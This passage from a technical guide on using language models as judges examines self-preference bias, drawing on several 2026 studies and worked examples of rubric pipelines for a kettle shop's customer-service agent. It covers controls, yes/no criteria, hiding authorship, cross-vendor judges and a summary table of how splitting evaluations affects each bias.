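Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, address this with a control. They take a question that the judge answered wrongly and measure the probability that it prefers its own answer to a better one. They then replace its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If $s_{\text{own}}$ and $s_{\text{other}}$ are the two probabilities, self-preference is

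$$s_{\text{own}} - s_{\text{other}}.$$

Llama 3.1 8B preferred its own wrong answers to mathematics problems 33% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 38% of the time, so it was not favouring its own text. The 33% alone would look like a strong bias. Qwen2.5 72B did favour its own text on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where it preferred its own wrong answers 62% of the time and other models' about 43%.

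Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control. The comparisons included a rerun of a 2024 experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, which had linked judges' preference for their own news summaries to their ability to recognise their own writing. With the control, neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 favoured its own summaries. However, GPT-5 supplied the quality labels for that rerun, and most of the judges in the study are several generations old.

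In the study by Zarei and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120b was both a summariser and a judge. Its win rate when it judged its own summaries was within 1.5 points of its win rate under the other three judges. For other pairs of judge and summariser, the win rate differed from the consensus by as much as 15 points, so any self-preference was much smaller than the ordinary disagreement between judges.

### Self-preference in yes/no criteria

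Self-preference may affect even a narrow yes/no module. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas". For each of 12 judges, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failing responses by the rate at which it wrongly passed failing responses from unrelated models. A ratio above 1 suggests self-preference.

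On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the ratio was above 1 for 11 of the 12 judges, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, GPT-5's ratio was 20, which is less alarming given that it judged 97% of the criteria correctly overall. The high ratio may also reflect a blind spot, since GPT-5 has already overlooked any bug left in a program it wrote. Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how hard all 12 judges found them, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in every group except the easiest, where it was 0. This rules out general difficulty as the main cause, but not a blind spot particular to GPT-5.

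Evidence from HealthBench's medical conversations is more relevant to chatbots. GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points more on a 100-point scale than its general leniency would predict, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 11 more. When Pombal and colleagues considered only the criteria that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5's ratio fell only from 1.52 to 1.46, so harder criteria for its own responses can't explain most of this result. However, a majority vote of five models determined what was correct, and the two Llama judges had ratios below 1.

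Self-preference was stronger for criteria that describe a fault than for those that describe something good, and stronger for communication than for accuracy. The first difference matters to the kettle shop because its criterion "the agent made a false promise" describes a fault. The shop could instead ask whether every promise fits the policy, although Pombal and colleagues did not test rewording the same criterion.

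Splitting the evaluation into separate criteria had mixed effects on self-preference. On IFEval, self-preference was much weaker with yes/no criteria than in pairwise judging, but slightly stronger when the judge assessed one criterion at a time than when it assessed them all at once. That comparison included only open-weight judges. The judge still reads the same text in the same style when each criterion has its own call.

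*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, also suggests that rubrics do little to reduce self-preference bias. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked it, and removing the rubric did not weaken the effect.

### Does it help to hide the author?

Hiding the author's name may not prevent self-preference, since a judge might respond to a text's style without knowing who wrote it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* reports that revealing the models' identities slightly reduced self-preference, by about 8%, so hiding them did not reduce it.

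In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of generated text to avoid differences in style. Self-preference disappeared when the selections had no labels showing who had made them. Judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true. The kettle shop should still leave model names out of its judge's prompts, but it can't assume this will remove self-preference.

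### Claude judging Claude

*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer can check whether a result depends on the judge. The study compared two ways of giving a customer-service agent a procedure. One agent had the whole procedure in its prompt. The other received instructions one step at a time from an orchestrator, a program that tracked the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 powered both agents, and Claude Sonnet also simulated the customers and judged the conversations.

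The judge scored 1,200 conversations about travel bookings, Zoom support and insurance claims, 200 for each version of the agent in each field. It rated them from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the agent with the whole procedure scored higher in all 15 comparisons. Dennis and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 score the same conversations with the same rubric. The table shows the results for two of the criteria.

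| Criterion | Field | Claude: whole procedure | Claude: step by step | GPT-4.1: whole procedure | GPT-4.1: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Travel | 4.96 | 4.32 | 4.98 | 4.78 |
| | Zoom | 4.99 | 4.55 | 5.00 | 4.66 |
| | Insurance | 4.83 | 4.39 | 4.93 | 4.35 |
| Naturalness | Travel | 5.00 | 4.84 | 4.01 | 3.99 |
| | Zoom | 5.00 | 4.64 | 4.04 | 4.02 |
| | Insurance | 5.00 | 4.58 | 4.02 | 3.96 |

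With GPT-4.1 as the judge, 11 of the 15 differences remained significant, and none significantly favoured the orchestrated agent. The advantages in task success, accuracy and consistency persisted in all three fields. The advantage in naturalness largely disappeared, and GPT-4.1 scored the orchestrated agent slightly higher in two fields for how gracefully it handled difficulties.

Dennis and colleagues consider the naturalness result consistent with self-preference. But Claude wrote both sets of conversations, so a simple preference for its own text would have raised both scores. To explain the difference, the bias would have to favour text that Claude wrote freely over text that it wrote under step-by-step instructions. GPT-4.1 may also not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference. In insurance, the gap of 0.06 was 0.34 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of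 only about 0.2 points, so GPT-4.1 must have given nearly every conversation a 4 for naturalness. Human ratings of a sample would help show which judge was right.

A developer could test for self-preference more directly by varying the writer as well as the judge. Suppose a Claude judge gives a Claude-based agent 4.6 and a GPT-based agent 4.2, while a GPT judge gives both 4.3. The gap between the agents is 0.4 points wider under the Claude judge, which a difference in overall strictness can't explain. But either Claude favours its own text or the GPT judge favours the GPT-based agent, and again only an outside standard can show which.

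How well a judge performs can also depend on which model wrote the conversations. In *RankJudge*, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked higher as a judge when it had written the conversations itself. The judges had to find a planted flaw, so its higher rank reflects better judging of its own conversations rather than higher scores for them.

### One model behind every module

If all of the kettle shop's modules use the same model, they are likely to share its preferences. Suppose the shop compares an agent built on that model with one from another vendor, and both agents fail each of five criteria in 10% of conversations. Each module misses 30% of the first agent's failures and 20% of the second's, and raises no false alarms. A single module then reports a failure rate of 7% for the first agent and 8% for the second, a difference of one percentage point.

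If the shop flags a conversation when any of the five modules reports a failure, and failures on different criteria are independent, it flags $1 - 0.92^5 = 34.1\%$ of the other vendor's conversations and $1 - 0.93^5 = 30.4\%$ of its own model's. Its own model's advantage grows from one point to 3.7 points, although both agents are equally good. If the shop averages the five failure rates instead, the advantage stays at one point.

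Combining judges from several vendors can reduce the problem. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges from different families, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20 to 4. On IFEval, the vote made no significant difference for any of the five. Judges from different vendors also share many errors, so a vote can leave some of the bias in place. The shop could check for bias more cheaply by having a second vendor's model grade a sample of conversations from both agents, then having staff label the cases where the two judges disagree.

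The table shows what splitting does to each bias and whether the evidence is a measurement or an inference.

| Bias | Test | Effect of splitting | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of two replies, pointwise modules | Swap the replies in a pairwise judge | Removes it | Inferred from the design |
| Order of two replies, several criteria in one pairwise call | Swap the replies | Adds to it in most settings | Measured on summaries |
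| Order of answer options | Shuffle the options | Leaves it, even with yes/no answers | Measured in pointwise judges; inferred for whole pipelines |
| Score labels | Replace digits with letters | Leaves it wherever modules use a scale | Measured in pointwise judges; inferred for whole pipelines |
| Order of criteria | Reorder the rubric | Separate calls remove it | Inferred from the design |
| Verbosity | Pad a reply without adding content | May reduce, leave or reverse it, depending on the criteria | Inferred |
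| Self-preference, yes/no criteria instead of pairwise judging | Compare wrong passes for the judge's own text and for other models' | Reduces it but leaves some | Measured on IFEval |
| Self-preference, one criterion per call instead of all at once | Same test in both modes | Adds slightly to it | Measured on IFEval with open-weight judges |
| Self-preference, one model in every module | Grade again with another vendor's model | Leaves it, and an any-failure rule can enlarge it | Inferred |
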